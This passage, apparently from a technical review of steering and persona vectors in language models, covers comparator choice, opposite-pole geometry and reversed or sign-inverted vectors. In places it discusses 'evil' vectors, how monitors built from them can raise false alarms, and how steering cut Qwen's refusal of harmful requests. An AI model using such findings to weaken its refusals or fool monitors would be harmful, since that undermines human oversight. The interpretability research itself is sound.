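A cosine of −0.3 would mean a share of 9%, and a cosine of −0.7 would mean 49%. The share will depend on the model and on the prompts for both poles, so it would be useful for anyone who publishes an evil vector to report it.

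The paper's characters suggest why the share could be large, and how to reduce it. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant along the axis, but the demon led to more harmful answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the first coordinate is distance from the assistant and the second is malice, with the assistant at (0, 0), the angel at (2, 0) and the demon at (2, 2). Then

$$\text{demon}-\text{assistant}=(2,2),\qquad \text{demon}-\text{angel}=(0,2).$$

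If an evil character is contrasted with a helpful assistant, half of the resulting vector's squared length comes from leaving the assistant persona. Contrasting the evil character with a kind one leaves only malice, because both characters are equally unlike an assistant. A kind character may therefore be the better comparator.

A monitor built from the first contrast could raise false alarms. In simulated conversations, models drifted away from the assistant end when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's nature, but stayed near it while helping with code. The monitor's reading for evil would therefore rise as a distressed user described their problems, even if the model's replies remained kind.

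The researchers had Qwen 3 32B play each of 275 characters and then asked it harmful questions. The further it had moved along the axis from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models. Squaring these shows that position on the axis explains 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. The connection also seems to be causal, because harmful answers to role-play prompts fell by nearly 60% when the researchers kept two models from moving too far from the assistant end. This caused no loss on tests of ability.

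The axis also includes kindness. The researchers added it to base models, which have had no training as assistants, and asked them to complete sentences about themselves. The models more often described supportive jobs, such as therapist, and more often called themselves friendly or kind. Removing this axis from an evil vector would therefore also remove part of the contrast between cruelty and kindness.

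### The same trait in different personas

The angel and demon example relies on the assumption that malice changes activations in the same way for every character. If activations were the sum of a persona component and a trait component, the persona would cancel whenever it was the same at both poles, as storytelling did in ojorgensen's sports example. Pirates, poets and assistants would then all give the same vector for assertiveness.

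*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, extracted vectors for the same traits while prompts had the model play different personas. The vectors changed materially with the persona. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how the vectors steered the model and how well they detected the traits.

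Keeping the persona constant doesn't remove its influence on the vector. Suppose the assertiveness vector is (2, 0) for the assistant and (1, 2) for a pirate, each taken from a perfectly matched pair. These vectors are 63 degrees apart. Their average, (1.5, 1), is 34 degrees from the first and 30 degrees from the second, so averaging over personas gives a compromise that may not suit any of them. The paper warns that vectors taken from the default assistant may work less well as a model moves away from that persona, which is when monitoring matters most. One remedy is to extract the vector under the persona in which it will be used, but in monitoring, that persona isn't always known in advance.

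### What the remedies can wrongly remove

The most direct remedy is to match the pairs so that the two texts differ only in the trait. Ogasawara and colleagues did this for warmth by keeping the advice and the facts constant. Matching works for any feature a writer can control, even if nobody knows which direction it corresponds to in the model. But people often express a trait through the feature the researcher wants to match. Cold replies are often curt, as Ogasawara and colleagues note, so making every cold reply as long as its warm partner would remove one natural way of being cold. The resulting vector might represent elaborate contempt better than ordinary coldness. Similarly, matching sycophantic and candid replies for agreement with the user would remove most of the sycophancy.

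Balancing the cells, as Peabody did, lets each text vary naturally and cancels the unwanted feature in the average. This works well when the feature adds the same amount everywhere, as the yes–no datasets show. It is less reliable when the feature interacts with the trait, as personas do, or when the gaps differ in size, as they do for thrift and generosity. It also needs examples for every cell, and balancing desirability, length and distance from the assistant would take eight kinds of text at each pole. Some of those cells, such as desirable evil, could only be filled with strained examples or with something other than the trait. For example, a charming villain might fill that cell but would also add charm to the vector.

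A third option is to build the vector first and then project out the unwanted direction. If $c$ is a vector of length one for the unwanted feature, the corrected vector is

$$v'=v-(v\cdot c)\,c.$$

This requires no new text, and it works perfectly in the thrift example if $c$ is exactly the desirability axis, since (2, 2) becomes (2, 0). But $c$ usually comes from another contrast, which has its own unwanted differences. Suppose the desirable people in the researcher's examples also save more, so that $c$ points along (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). The corrected vector is then (0.8, −0.4), which has lost 60% of the saving component and points towards undesirable thrift.

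Kuli's experiments show the same danger in a model. Kuli found the main direction that the four emotion vectors shared and removed different amounts of it from each vector before steering:

| Shared direction removed | Probability of anger when steering towards anger | Probability of happiness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 0.334 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.162 |
| Three-quarters | 0.119 | 0.081 |
| All | 0.016 | 0.040 |

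Removing half of the excitement from the vector made anger the stronger emotion for the first time. Removing all of it left a vector that produced almost no anger, probably because excitement is part of what makes a voice sound angry. For surprise, removing any amount made steering worse. A researcher can't know the right amount without testing the steered output, and an amount that works for one trait may ruin steering for another.

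Nguyen and colleagues' analysis gives a way to estimate in advance the loss from projecting out an unwanted direction. If that direction has a cosine of $\varepsilon$ with the steering vector, the projection removes a share $\varepsilon^2$ of the squared distance between the two sets' averages. It makes the sets easier to separate only if it reduces the scatter within each set by a larger share. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the loss is 4%, which is usually worth accepting. With $\varepsilon=0.9$, close to the value for anger and the shared direction in Kuli's study, it is 81%. Nguyen and colleagues used the projection only to diagnose how the answer axis affected their measurements, and did not apply it when steering.

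Ogasawara and colleagues' corrected coordinates account for the overlap between vectors, which ordinary projection does not. Suppose the sycophancy vector is (1, 0) and the warmth vector is (0.8, 0.6). An ordinary projection gives a purely warm activation at (0.8, 0.6) a sycophancy score of 0.8 because the vectors overlap. The corrected coordinates describe the same activation as zero sycophancy and one unit of warmth. The method changes how far to push along each vector but not the vectors themselves, so steering towards more warmth still moves the activation along (0.8, 0.6). Any warmth that the original examples put into the sycophancy vector is still there, which may be why the best combined setting left the model less warm than it was without steering.

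## Whether a model places opposites on one line

The average activations for kind text and cruel text always lie on a line, because any two points do. Testing whether a model represents kindness and cruelty as opposites therefore requires a third point, the average for neutral text. The directions from neutral to kind and from neutral to cruel are exactly opposite if the neutral average lies on the line between the other two, but not if it lies off that line.

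### The common-neutral cosine

The test builds a vector for each pole against the same neutral set and takes the cosine between them:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{(\mu_+-\mu_0)\cdot(\mu_--\mu_0)}{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_0\rVert\,\lVert\mu_--\mu_0\rVert}.$$

A cosine of −1 between the vectors from neutral text to each pole means the poles lie on one line, with neutral text between them. A cosine of zero suggests the poles have separate directions, and a positive cosine means they share something that neutral text lacks.

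In the earlier example with separate coordinates for love, hate and intensity, the vectors for love and hate are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their cosine is +0.5, although they share only intensity. A cosine of zero is ambiguous, because perfect opposites that are both intense also produce it, as in the version with a single coordinate for love and hate.

The pooled contrast makes the problem easier to see. Let $p=\frac{1}{2}(\mu_++\mu_-)-\mu_0$ be the pooled contrast and $h=\frac{1}{2}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ be half the opposite contrast. The two vectors are then $p+h$ and $p-h$. If neutral text is equally far from both poles, the cosine is

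$$\cos\theta=\frac{\lVert p\rVert^2-\lVert h\rVert^2}{\lVert p\rVert^2+\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

Only $p$ depends on the neutral text. As the neutral text moves away from the midpoint between the poles, $p$ grows and the cosine approaches +1. If the neutral set were computer code, the vectors for love and hate would probably point in similar directions, as would those for almost any other two kinds of prose.

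| Neutral text | Cosine if love and hate are one coordinate | Cosine if they are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Unemotional | 0 | 0.5 |
| Intense, but neither loving nor hateful | −1 | 0 |
| An equal mix of loving and hateful | −1 | −1 |

Intense text about something else, such as commentary on a close race, gives the right answer in both cases. Unemotional text makes the poles look more alike than they are. A mixture of loving and hateful text always gives −1 because its average is the midpoint between the two poles.

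It therefore makes sense to run the test with several neutral sets and on unrelated pairs of traits. A cosine of −0.2 between love and hate would be stronger evidence of opposition if unrelated emotions typically scored +0.5 against the same neutral text. An error in the neutral average also shifts both vectors the same way, which tends to raise the cosine. Using a different half of the neutral texts for each pole avoids this.

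### Vectors that are antiparallel by construction

If each of two opposing traits serves as the other's comparator, a strongly negative cosine between their vectors is not evidence that the model places them on one line. The vectors are $A-B$ and $B-A$, which have a cosine of −1 whatever $A$ and $B$ are, even if they are as unrelated as bread recipes and tax advice. Checking this cosine is nonetheless a common shortcut.

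The problem is weaker but remains if only one vector uses the opposing trait as its comparator. With separate coordinates for love and hate, love minus hate is (1, −1, 0) and hate minus neutral is (0, 1, 1), so their cosine is −0.5. The same three sets of text can give a cosine of −1, −0.5 or +0.5, depending on the comparators.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the persona-vector pipeline to make vectors for both poles of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5-7B. They report strongly negative cosines between opposing poles and conclude that these confirm the traits' "antithetical nature". The example prompts they print are for "consistent", the low pole of openness. The eliciting prompt asks for traditional and established methods, and the suppressing prompt asks for "innovative and novel approaches", which is close to their definition of "inventive", the high pole.

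The objection therefore applies to the inventive–consistent pair. Even if the inventive vector used a neutral comparator, the consistent vector subtracts inventive text, which would lower their cosine. The same pipeline wrote the prompts for the other eight poles, so the objection probably applies to them too, though perhaps less strongly, because a prompt that suppresses nervousness could ask for calm or only for no sign of worry. The traits may still be opposites in the model, but these cosines can't establish whether they are.

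Traits that aren't opposites can also have strongly negative cosines. Calm and careless belong to different Big Five traits, yet their vectors had a cosine of −0.71. Calm and dependable had a cosine of +0.75, which is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its vectors as approximately orthogonal. Feng and colleagues attribute these values to stereotypes in the training text. Another possible explanation is that the vectors share a component along the Assistant Axis, since calm and dependable may both be typical of the default assistant while careless is not.

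### Opposed vectors and unequal control

If two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, one might expect them to control the two poles about equally well. In Feng and colleagues' experiments they did not. A judge scored how strongly Qwen2.5-7B's responses showed each pole when the researchers added that pole's own vector:

| Trait | Pole | No steering | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
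| Openness | Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| | Consistent | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Conscientiousness | Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| | Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Extraversion | Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| | Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| | Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Neuroticism | Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
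| | Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The scores for dependable, compassionate and calm started above 90 and had little room to rise, but that doesn't explain the other differences. At $\alpha=2$, the outgoing vector covered 96% of the distance between the unsteered score and 100, while the solitary vector covered 46% and the self-interested vector 14%. A cosine compares only the directions of two vectors, so it doesn't measure where the model starts or how readily its output changes under steering.

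The imbalance also depends on the test. On PersonalityBench, a separate set of questions scored from 1 to 5, all ten poles in Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored between 4.46 and 4.94. The low pole of agreeableness, here called "antagonistic", reached 4.75, although the same pole, called "self-interest", had barely moved in Qwen. The model, the judge and the name of the pole all differed, so it is hard to say which mattered.

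Steering toward one trait changed other traits less than one might expect from the cosines between their vectors. The vectors for nervous and careless had a cosine of 0.60, but adding the nervous vector at $\alpha=2$ raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by only 15.4.

### The sentiment triangle

Sentiment is a better test of the geometry, because researchers have large collections of text with human ratings across the whole range. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) used 19,257 rated sentences from sources including Facebook posts, newspapers, Danish hymns and Hemingway. They studied a sentence-embedding model, which turns a whole sentence into one vector and does not write text, so the results may not carry over to chat models.

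They averaged the vectors for negative, neutral and positive sentences in each of three collections, then compared the steps from negative to neutral, from neutral to positive, and from negative to positive. If the neutral average lay on the line between the other two, the cosine between any two steps would be 1. The cosines were high, but each shorter step aligned better with the full negative-to-positive step than with the other shorter step, so the three averages form a triangle.

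We learn little from that ordering alone, because it holds in any triangle. The angle between the two short steps equals the sum of the angles they make with the long one, so the short steps always align worst with each other. The high cosines are more informative. Reversing the step from negative to neutral gives the common-neutral test, where the cosine would be clearly negative but not −1. In this model, positive and negative sentiment are close to opposites, with neutral text somewhat to one side.

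Lyngbaek and colleagues isolated the sideways part by taking the vector from the negative average to the neutral average and removing its component along the negative-to-positive axis. When they plotted the literary sentences on the axis and this leftover direction, the points formed a banana-shaped curve. They conclude that neutral text has content of its own beyond lacking sentiment. Another possible explanation is intensity. In a separate check on one collection, they found that sentences rated further from the average, in either direction, also had higher ratings for emotional arousal. Intensity would then separate both poles from neutral text, as it does in the love and hate example.

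Their definition of neutral probably makes the triangle flatter. It includes every sentence rated within one standard deviation of the collection's average, which would be about two-thirds of the sentences if the ratings were normally distributed. Many of these would be mildly positive or negative, and together they pull the neutral average towards the midpoint. If love and hate are perfect opposites, raising the neutral set's intensity from zero to half that of the poles changes the common-neutral cosine from 0 to −0.6. A stricter selection of unemotional sentences would probably show a larger bend.

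A straight axis built from the literary collection still ranked Facebook posts almost as well as one built from the posts themselves. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.68 for the other axis. Scores along a line can therefore be useful even when the model places opposites only roughly on it.

### Variation within neutral text

Neutral texts also differ from one another, and some of that variation can dominate the cosine between two directions. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied this in two small Qwen2.5 models. They built vectors for eight emotions, each against the average of the other seven, and subtracted the four unpleasant vectors from the four pleasant ones to get an axis of pleasantness. They compared this axis with an ordinary sentiment direction, the average for positive texts minus that for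 negative texts. The two should be similar, but in the smaller model their cosine on tweets was only 0.08.

Khan and colleagues then ran the models on 12,810 neutral texts and found the main direction in which the activations varied. In the smaller model, this one direction accounted for 99.7% of the variance. Removing it from the emotion vectors changed the cosines considerably:

| Model | Sentiment data | Before removal | After removal |
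|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Film reviews | 0.041 | 0.599 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Tweets | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Film reviews | 0.232 | 0.551 |

The correction also improved steering. At the highest steering strength tested, the original pleasantness axis shifted the smaller model's preference for the label "positive" over "negative" on tweets by 0.11, less than the best of 50 random directions (0.19). The corrected axis shifted it by 0.39, almost as much as the sentiment direction itself (0.40). The original emotion vectors already contained information about sentiment, though. A classifier that used them identified the sentiment of tweets with 88.7% accuracy, slightly better than one that used the corrected vectors (88.0%).

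The common-neutral test has the same problem. Suppose love and hate lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second coordinate varies widely across all texts for reasons unrelated to the trait. If the neutral average is at (0, −3), the cosine between the vectors from neutral to love and from neutral to hate is +0.8, even though love and hate are perfect opposites. Removing the second coordinate changes the cosine to −1. Anyone running the test should therefore report the cosine before and after removing unrelated variation, and check that this hasn't also removed part of the trait.

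### An axis from nine emotions

Researchers can also look for a line without choosing its poles first. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) collected about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine categories: four unpleasant emotions, four pleasant ones and neutral. Radwan averaged a model's activations for each category and took the direction in which the nine averages varied most. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this direction ranked a positive film review above a negative one 77% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. Pleasant and unpleasant text evidently lie towards opposite ends of this direction.

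Radwan also found that the pleasantness axis was nearly orthogonal to directions drawn from pairs, with an average absolute cosine of 0.038. The pairs stood for about 100 categorical concepts, not emotional opposites like joy and sadness, so there is no reason to expect their directions to align with pleasantness. The result therefore doesn't show that axes built from opposites miss the model's real axis of pleasantness. Testing that would require comparing the axis with directions such as joy minus sadness or tenderness minus anger.

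The same procedure gave a different axis when Radwan applied it to a model trained on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, taken while people watched emotional videos. Joy scored +0.71 on the axis, fear +0.69 and neutral +0.02, and of the eight emotions only sadness fell below neutral. The axis seems to measure arousal, and it distinguished pleasant from unpleasant videos no better than chance. A direction trained on pleasant and unpleasant labels did much better and had a cosine of only 0.18 with the first axis. This is the love and hate problem in real data, because the emotions differed more in intensity than in pleasantness, which hid the opposition between pleasant and unpleasant.

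The amount of neutral text can determine which difference becomes the main direction. Suppose that pleasant emotions lie at $(1,s)$, unpleasant ones at $(-1,s)$ and neutral text at $(0,0)$, where $s$ is intensity. With four categories of each emotion and one neutral category, intensity becomes the main direction only if $s$ is greater than 3. With eight neutral categories, $s$ only has to exceed about 1.4. Adding neutral topics could therefore change the main direction from pleasantness to intensity without any change in the model.

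Adding Radwan's axis to the activations changed the sentiment of the output in Llama and Mistral models, but had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma models. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that, at least in Qwen, this may be because one large direction unrelated to emotion dominates the axis, so most of what is added has nothing to do with emotion. This is only a guess, because Radwan tested newer Qwen models than they did, but it would be easy to check by repeating their correction on the newer models.

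### Opposed values on Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones across from each other. Self-direction, for example, lies roughly opposite conformity. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values, each 18 degrees from the next. If steering vectors reproduced this circle exactly, any two values $k$ steps apart would have a cosine of $\cos(18^\circ k)$, which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for exact opposites.

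For each value, the researchers collected questions with one answer that expressed the value and one meant to be neutral about it. They took the difference of means, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, and compared the cosines for all 190 pairs with the prediction. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation was 0.46 with this method, 0.51 with a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many separate features), and only 0.22 with the model's unprocessed activations. The fit improved with model size. Instruction tuning made it worse, lowering the correlation for the difference of means from 0.46 to 0.24.

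A rank correlation shows that compatible values tend to be more similar than conflicting ones, which is a weaker result than finding opposites on one line. The average cosine within families of related values was 0.39 higher than the average between opposing groups, whereas in a perfect circle the gap would be well above 1.

Some of the structure may also come from the data, because one argument can express several values and so contribute to several vectors. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation for the difference of means fell from 0.46 to 0.32, but the correlation for unprocessed activations also fell. Paraphrasing every question and answer made almost no difference, so the wording is unlikely to explain the result.

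Subtracting the average vector removes whatever all the values share relative to neutral text. If every value had used the same neutral set, that set would have cancelled completely, leaving 20 average contrasts. The step also creates some opposition. When $K$ vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average cosine is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

For 20 values this is only −0.05. For two it is −1, so centring just love and hate would make them antiparallel by construction.

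In practice, each value had its own "neutral" answers. For about 97% of the data, these were rebuttals written by a language model, for example disputing the facts or pointing out harmful side effects. Centring removes the general difference between supporting and opposing a proposal, but not differences specific to one value. If a rebuttal to a security measure is based on lost freedom, subtracting it also removes some self-direction from the security vector, which pushes the two values apart. Checking how often the rebuttals appeal to the opposing value would show whether this matters. The researchers manually audited 100 generated answers and judged 89 valid.

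Here too, vectors could steer well without good geometry. Some methods train a vector directly to change the model's answers instead of averaging activations. One of these made the base Qwen model choose value-aligned answers 9.6 percentage points more often, close to the 11.7 points for the difference of means, but its vectors had no significant relationship to the circle.

The researchers also steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. With difference-of-means vectors, compatible values gained more than opposing ones. The researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each tested value's average change from the scores, so a negative score means that a value did worse than expected, though it may still have risen.

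### Scoring a model between three anchors

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use the same three points to measure a model's personality. For each Big Five trait, they run the model with a prompt that promotes the trait, one that avoids it and one that is neutral. They then find how far along the line from the negative pole to the positive one the neutral average falls:

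$$c=\frac{(\mu_0-\mu_-)\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert^2}.$$

They limit $c$ to the range from 0 to 1. A judge scores the responses at the two poles, giving average scores $s_-$ and $s_+$, and the model's score for the trait is $s_-+c\,(s_+-s_-)$. If the poles score 10 and 90 and the neutral average falls a quarter of the way from the low pole to the high one, the model scores 30.

The interpolated scores were more stable than those from questionnaires or from judging the model's ordinary responses. Across ten sets of questions about extraversion, Qwen2.5-7B's judged responses averaged 58.8 with a standard deviation of 15.3, while its interpolated scores averaged 42.9 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The more stable scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Llama-3-8B scored 12 for neuroticism when the judge rated its responses and 32 by interpolation, and the method doesn't show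 which is closer to the truth.

The calculation does not measure how far the neutral average lies from the line. In the example with separate coordinates for love and hate, unemotional text at (0, 0, 0), mixed text at (0.5, 0.5, 1) and intense but unrelated text at (0, 0, 1) all give $c=0.5$. A model whose text showed no emotion would therefore get the same score as one whose text alternated between love and hate.

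The neutral prompt matters more here than in any of the other studies, because its position on the line is the measurement. If the poles score 0 and 100, a rewording that moves the neutral average by a tenth of the distance between them changes the model's score by ten points. Ma and colleagues varied the questions and the wording of the positive and negative prompts but kept everything else fixed, including the neutral prompt, so their standard deviations do not include error from its wording.

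Their neutral prompt also differs in purpose from neutral text in the cosine test. It is meant to bring out the model's usual manner, which may be far from the middle. Qwen and Llama, for example, both scored above 90 for agreeableness. If a cosine test used that prompt as its neutral set, the vector to the agreeable pole would be very short, and sampling noise could easily determine its direction.

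Ma and colleagues assume that the neutral average lies on the line between the poles, but acknowledge that it may not. Reporting the common-neutral cosine beside each score would show how well this assumption holds, and they already compute the three averages needed for the cosine.

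## What happens when the vector is reversed

Multiplying a steering vector by −1 reverses its direction, and researchers often assume that this also reverses its effect on the text. *Persona Non Grata* gets low conscientiousness this way and relies heavily on the assumption. For a persona that combines manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, it adds the vectors for openness and extraversion and subtracts those for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. If subtraction doesn't produce the low end of a trait, three of that persona's five components are wrong.

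### Three possible outcomes

Subtracting a vector can make the opposite trait appear, or it can make the original trait fade without replacing it. It can also break the text down or turn it into something unrelated to either end. The comparator partly determines which of these happens, as the example with separate coordinates for love, hate and intensity shows:

| Vector subtracted | Starting from loving text (1, 0, 1) | Starting from neutral text (0, 0, 0) |
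|---|---|---|
| Opposite contrast (1, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Absence contrast (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) |

Subtracting the opposite contrast turns loving text exactly into hateful text, while subtracting the absence contrast turns it into neutral text. Starting from neutral text, both subtractions lead to points unlike any of the examples. Subtracting the absence contrast gives less love and less intensity than neutral text, and it is hard to guess what a model would write there.

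The opposite does appear in some experiments. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, built opposite contrasts from 5,000 examples of each end of each Big Five trait, then added and subtracted them in five models of 4 to 24 billion parameters. A GPT judge scored the responses from 1 to 5 for the trait and for fluency. Averaged over the five models, the scores were:

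| Trait | Trait: subtracted | Trait: no steering | Trait: added | Fluency: subtracted | Fluency: no steering | Fluency: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Extraversion | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Agreeableness | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Neuroticism | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

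Subtracting the vector lowered the trait score in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and trait. In the remaining one, the score was already at the minimum of 1. This is good evidence that reversing a vector can work when the comparator shows the opposing trait, but it isn't conclusive, because a response could get a low score for extraversion by being shy or by merely lacking enthusiasm. The researchers also chose steering strengths that kept fluency at about 3.5 or above, so the table largely excludes breakdowns.

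Subtracting the vector lowered fluency scores more than adding it did for four of the traits, but for neuroticism, adding it lowered them more. The larger drop always came from steering away from a calm, organised and friendly assistant.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) found a similar imbalance in Qwen2.5-7B, using vectors that contrast a trait with neutral prompts. Subtracting these vectors made responses more neutral, as expected when one end of the axis is the absence of the trait. Steering too strongly in either direction damaged coherence, but the damage came sooner and grew faster when the vector was added, which pushed ordinary responses toward an extreme persona.

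A small exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B-IT used a vector that contrasted a salesman who spins a car's flaws as features with an honest mechanic. Subtracting the vector tended to remove hostile or gushing personas and leave a dry report of the facts in the prompt. On subjects other than cars, adding it mostly produced dramatic rhetoric, then incoherent text, instead of subtle spin. This evidence is only anecdotal, because the vector was built from five questions, the labels were assigned by eye, and only one random vector was used for comparison. Still, it illustrates why a vector's name may fit one direction better than the other.

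### Effects that do not change sign

There is a general reason why opposite vectors need not have opposite effects. Let $f(\alpha)$ be any score of the output, such as kindness or coherence, when we add $\alpha v$ to the activations. If the score changes smoothly, then for moderate $\alpha$

$$f(\alpha)\approx f(0)+b\,\alpha+c\,\alpha^2.$$

Reversing the vector changes the sign of $b\,\alpha$ but leaves $c\,\alpha^2$ unchanged. At low strength the first term dominates, so reversing the vector reverses its effect, provided $b$ isn't zero. At higher strength the squared term dominates, and both signs move the score the same way. Coherence, for example, is usually close to its maximum without steering, so $b$ is small, $c$ is negative, and strong steering in either direction lowers it.

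A simple check is to measure the trait score with the vector added, with it subtracted, and without steering. Half the difference between the two steered scores is the part of the effect that reverses, and the gap between their average and the unsteered score is the part that doesn't. If the part that doesn't reverse is larger, most of the effect does not depend on the direction of the trait axis.

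### Vectors with the wrong sign

Adding a vector sometimes weakens the trait it is named after, as when Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer. A difference of means always points from the comparator to the target pole, but this only describes where the two sets of text lie. The model's later layers may not respond to a push in that direction by strengthening the trait.

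Bhandari and colleagues choose the vector's sign before steering. They push the model slightly in each direction on neutral prompts and keep the sign that changes its next-word probabilities more. They then check a few responses and flip the sign if the responses show the low end of the trait. This check is essential, because the direction that causes the larger change isn't necessarily the right one. An agreeable model, for instance, may change more when pushed towards hostility.

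Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report that sign errors are common. They built standard contrastive vectors from 20 pairs of examples for each of four tasks: positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful replies and refusal of harmful requests. On three of the tasks, the vectors had the wrong sign at most layers. The honest disagreement vector was inverted in all three models they tested, the respectful replies vector in Llama-3.1-8B, and the refusal vector in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

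Their main measure of inversion probably exaggerates the problem. It subtracts the probability of an unwanted first word from that of a wanted one, such as "Actually" at the start of a correction, and counts a negative result as steering in the wrong direction. But the result can also be negative because the model already gave the unwanted word a higher probability before steering. Random vectors failed this test on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, but they would fail on about half if the test measured only the change caused by steering. The published examples of inverted vectors also have scores close to zero, between −0.006 and −0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1.

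The free responses are better evidence. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. Adding the refusal vector should have raised this rate, but instead lowered it to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. If the sign were the only problem, subtracting the vector should have raised the rate above 78%, but at one layer it gave 68%. The average of the two results is 52% to 56%, which is 22 to 26 points below the unsteered rate, and each result is only 12 to 16 points from that average. Most of the loss therefore occurred with both signs. Adding and subtracting the vector may both have damaged the text, since the scoring looked for typical refusal phrases and would often miss an incoherent refusal. Removing a small, unstable component from the original vector, without flipping its sign, raised refusals to 98% at the layer where subtraction gave 68%.

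Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) report more convincing sign errors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and computed a difference of means for each head's output. Some of these vectors separated the two sets of text very well, yet adding them consistently weakened the trait and subtracting them strengthened it. This happened in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and across five concepts, including short-sightedness and traits related to truthfulness.

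A thermostat behaves similarly. Its sensor reads higher in a warm room, but if you warm the sensor with a lamp, the heating turns off and the room gets colder. A head might likewise register that a trait is already present, so that later layers add less of it. This is a conjecture, and Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

They did find a way to detect the error without generating any text. They steer one head with its own vector $\mu_{\text{up}}$, then look at a later head whose vector $\mu_{\text{down}}$ also separates the two sets. If $a(q)$ is the later head's normal output on text $q$ and $a'(q)$ is its output under steering, the response is

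$$\kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a'(q)-a(q))\cdot\mu_{\text{down}}\bigr]}{\text{standard deviation of } a(q)\cdot\mu_{\text{down}}}.$$

A normal vector raises the later heads' readings for the trait, while an inverted one lowers them, as though the trait had disappeared. Torop and colleagues used this test to choose signs for Inference-Time Intervention, a method that steers the heads whose outputs best separate the two sets. Flipping the signs that the test identified improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The persona vectors in most of the papers discussed here act on the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many heads, so inversion may be less common there. Generating a few responses with each sign and having a judge score them for both poles is still a basic check that takes little compute.

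### Separation between the poles

Choosing two very different poles does not guarantee a strong vector. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from using em dashes and talking like a pirate to narcissism and imitating Marie Curie. The separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly the trait appeared in the steered text (correlation −0.045, p = 0.756).

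The choice of poles may still matter despite this result. The negative prompts were for "opposite or neutral behavior", so the vectors mixed contrasts with a trait's opposite and contrasts with its absence. Bas and Novak also compared separation with the final trait score rather than with the change from the unsteered score, so a trait that the model shows without steering could score highly even if its vector did nothing.

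They also measured separation without considering how much the examples vary within each set. Braun (2025) accounted for this variation in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and reached the opposite conclusion. On 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, steering Llama 2 7B Chat was more reliable when the two sets of examples were well separated along the vector relative to their spread. By this measure, sets whose averages are 2 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, are better separated than sets whose averages are 4 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 4. Steering was also more reliable when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, so both findings suggest choosing consistent examples over extreme ones.

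Bas and Novak used only positive strengths. As they increased the strength, the trait score rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence dropped towards zero. Since incoherent text also scores low, a falling trait score doesn't by itself show that reversing a vector has produced the opposite trait. Experiments that subtract a vector should therefore also report coherence and a score for the opposing trait.

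### Training both signs together

Another approach is to train the vector so that both signs work. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed that the activation at an answer letter can be a poor guide to what a model will write. In one example, they asked Llama 2 7B Chat whether to secretly keep a buried fortune, filled in the greedy answer for it and added a wealth-seeking vector, but the model still recommended honesty in the text that followed.

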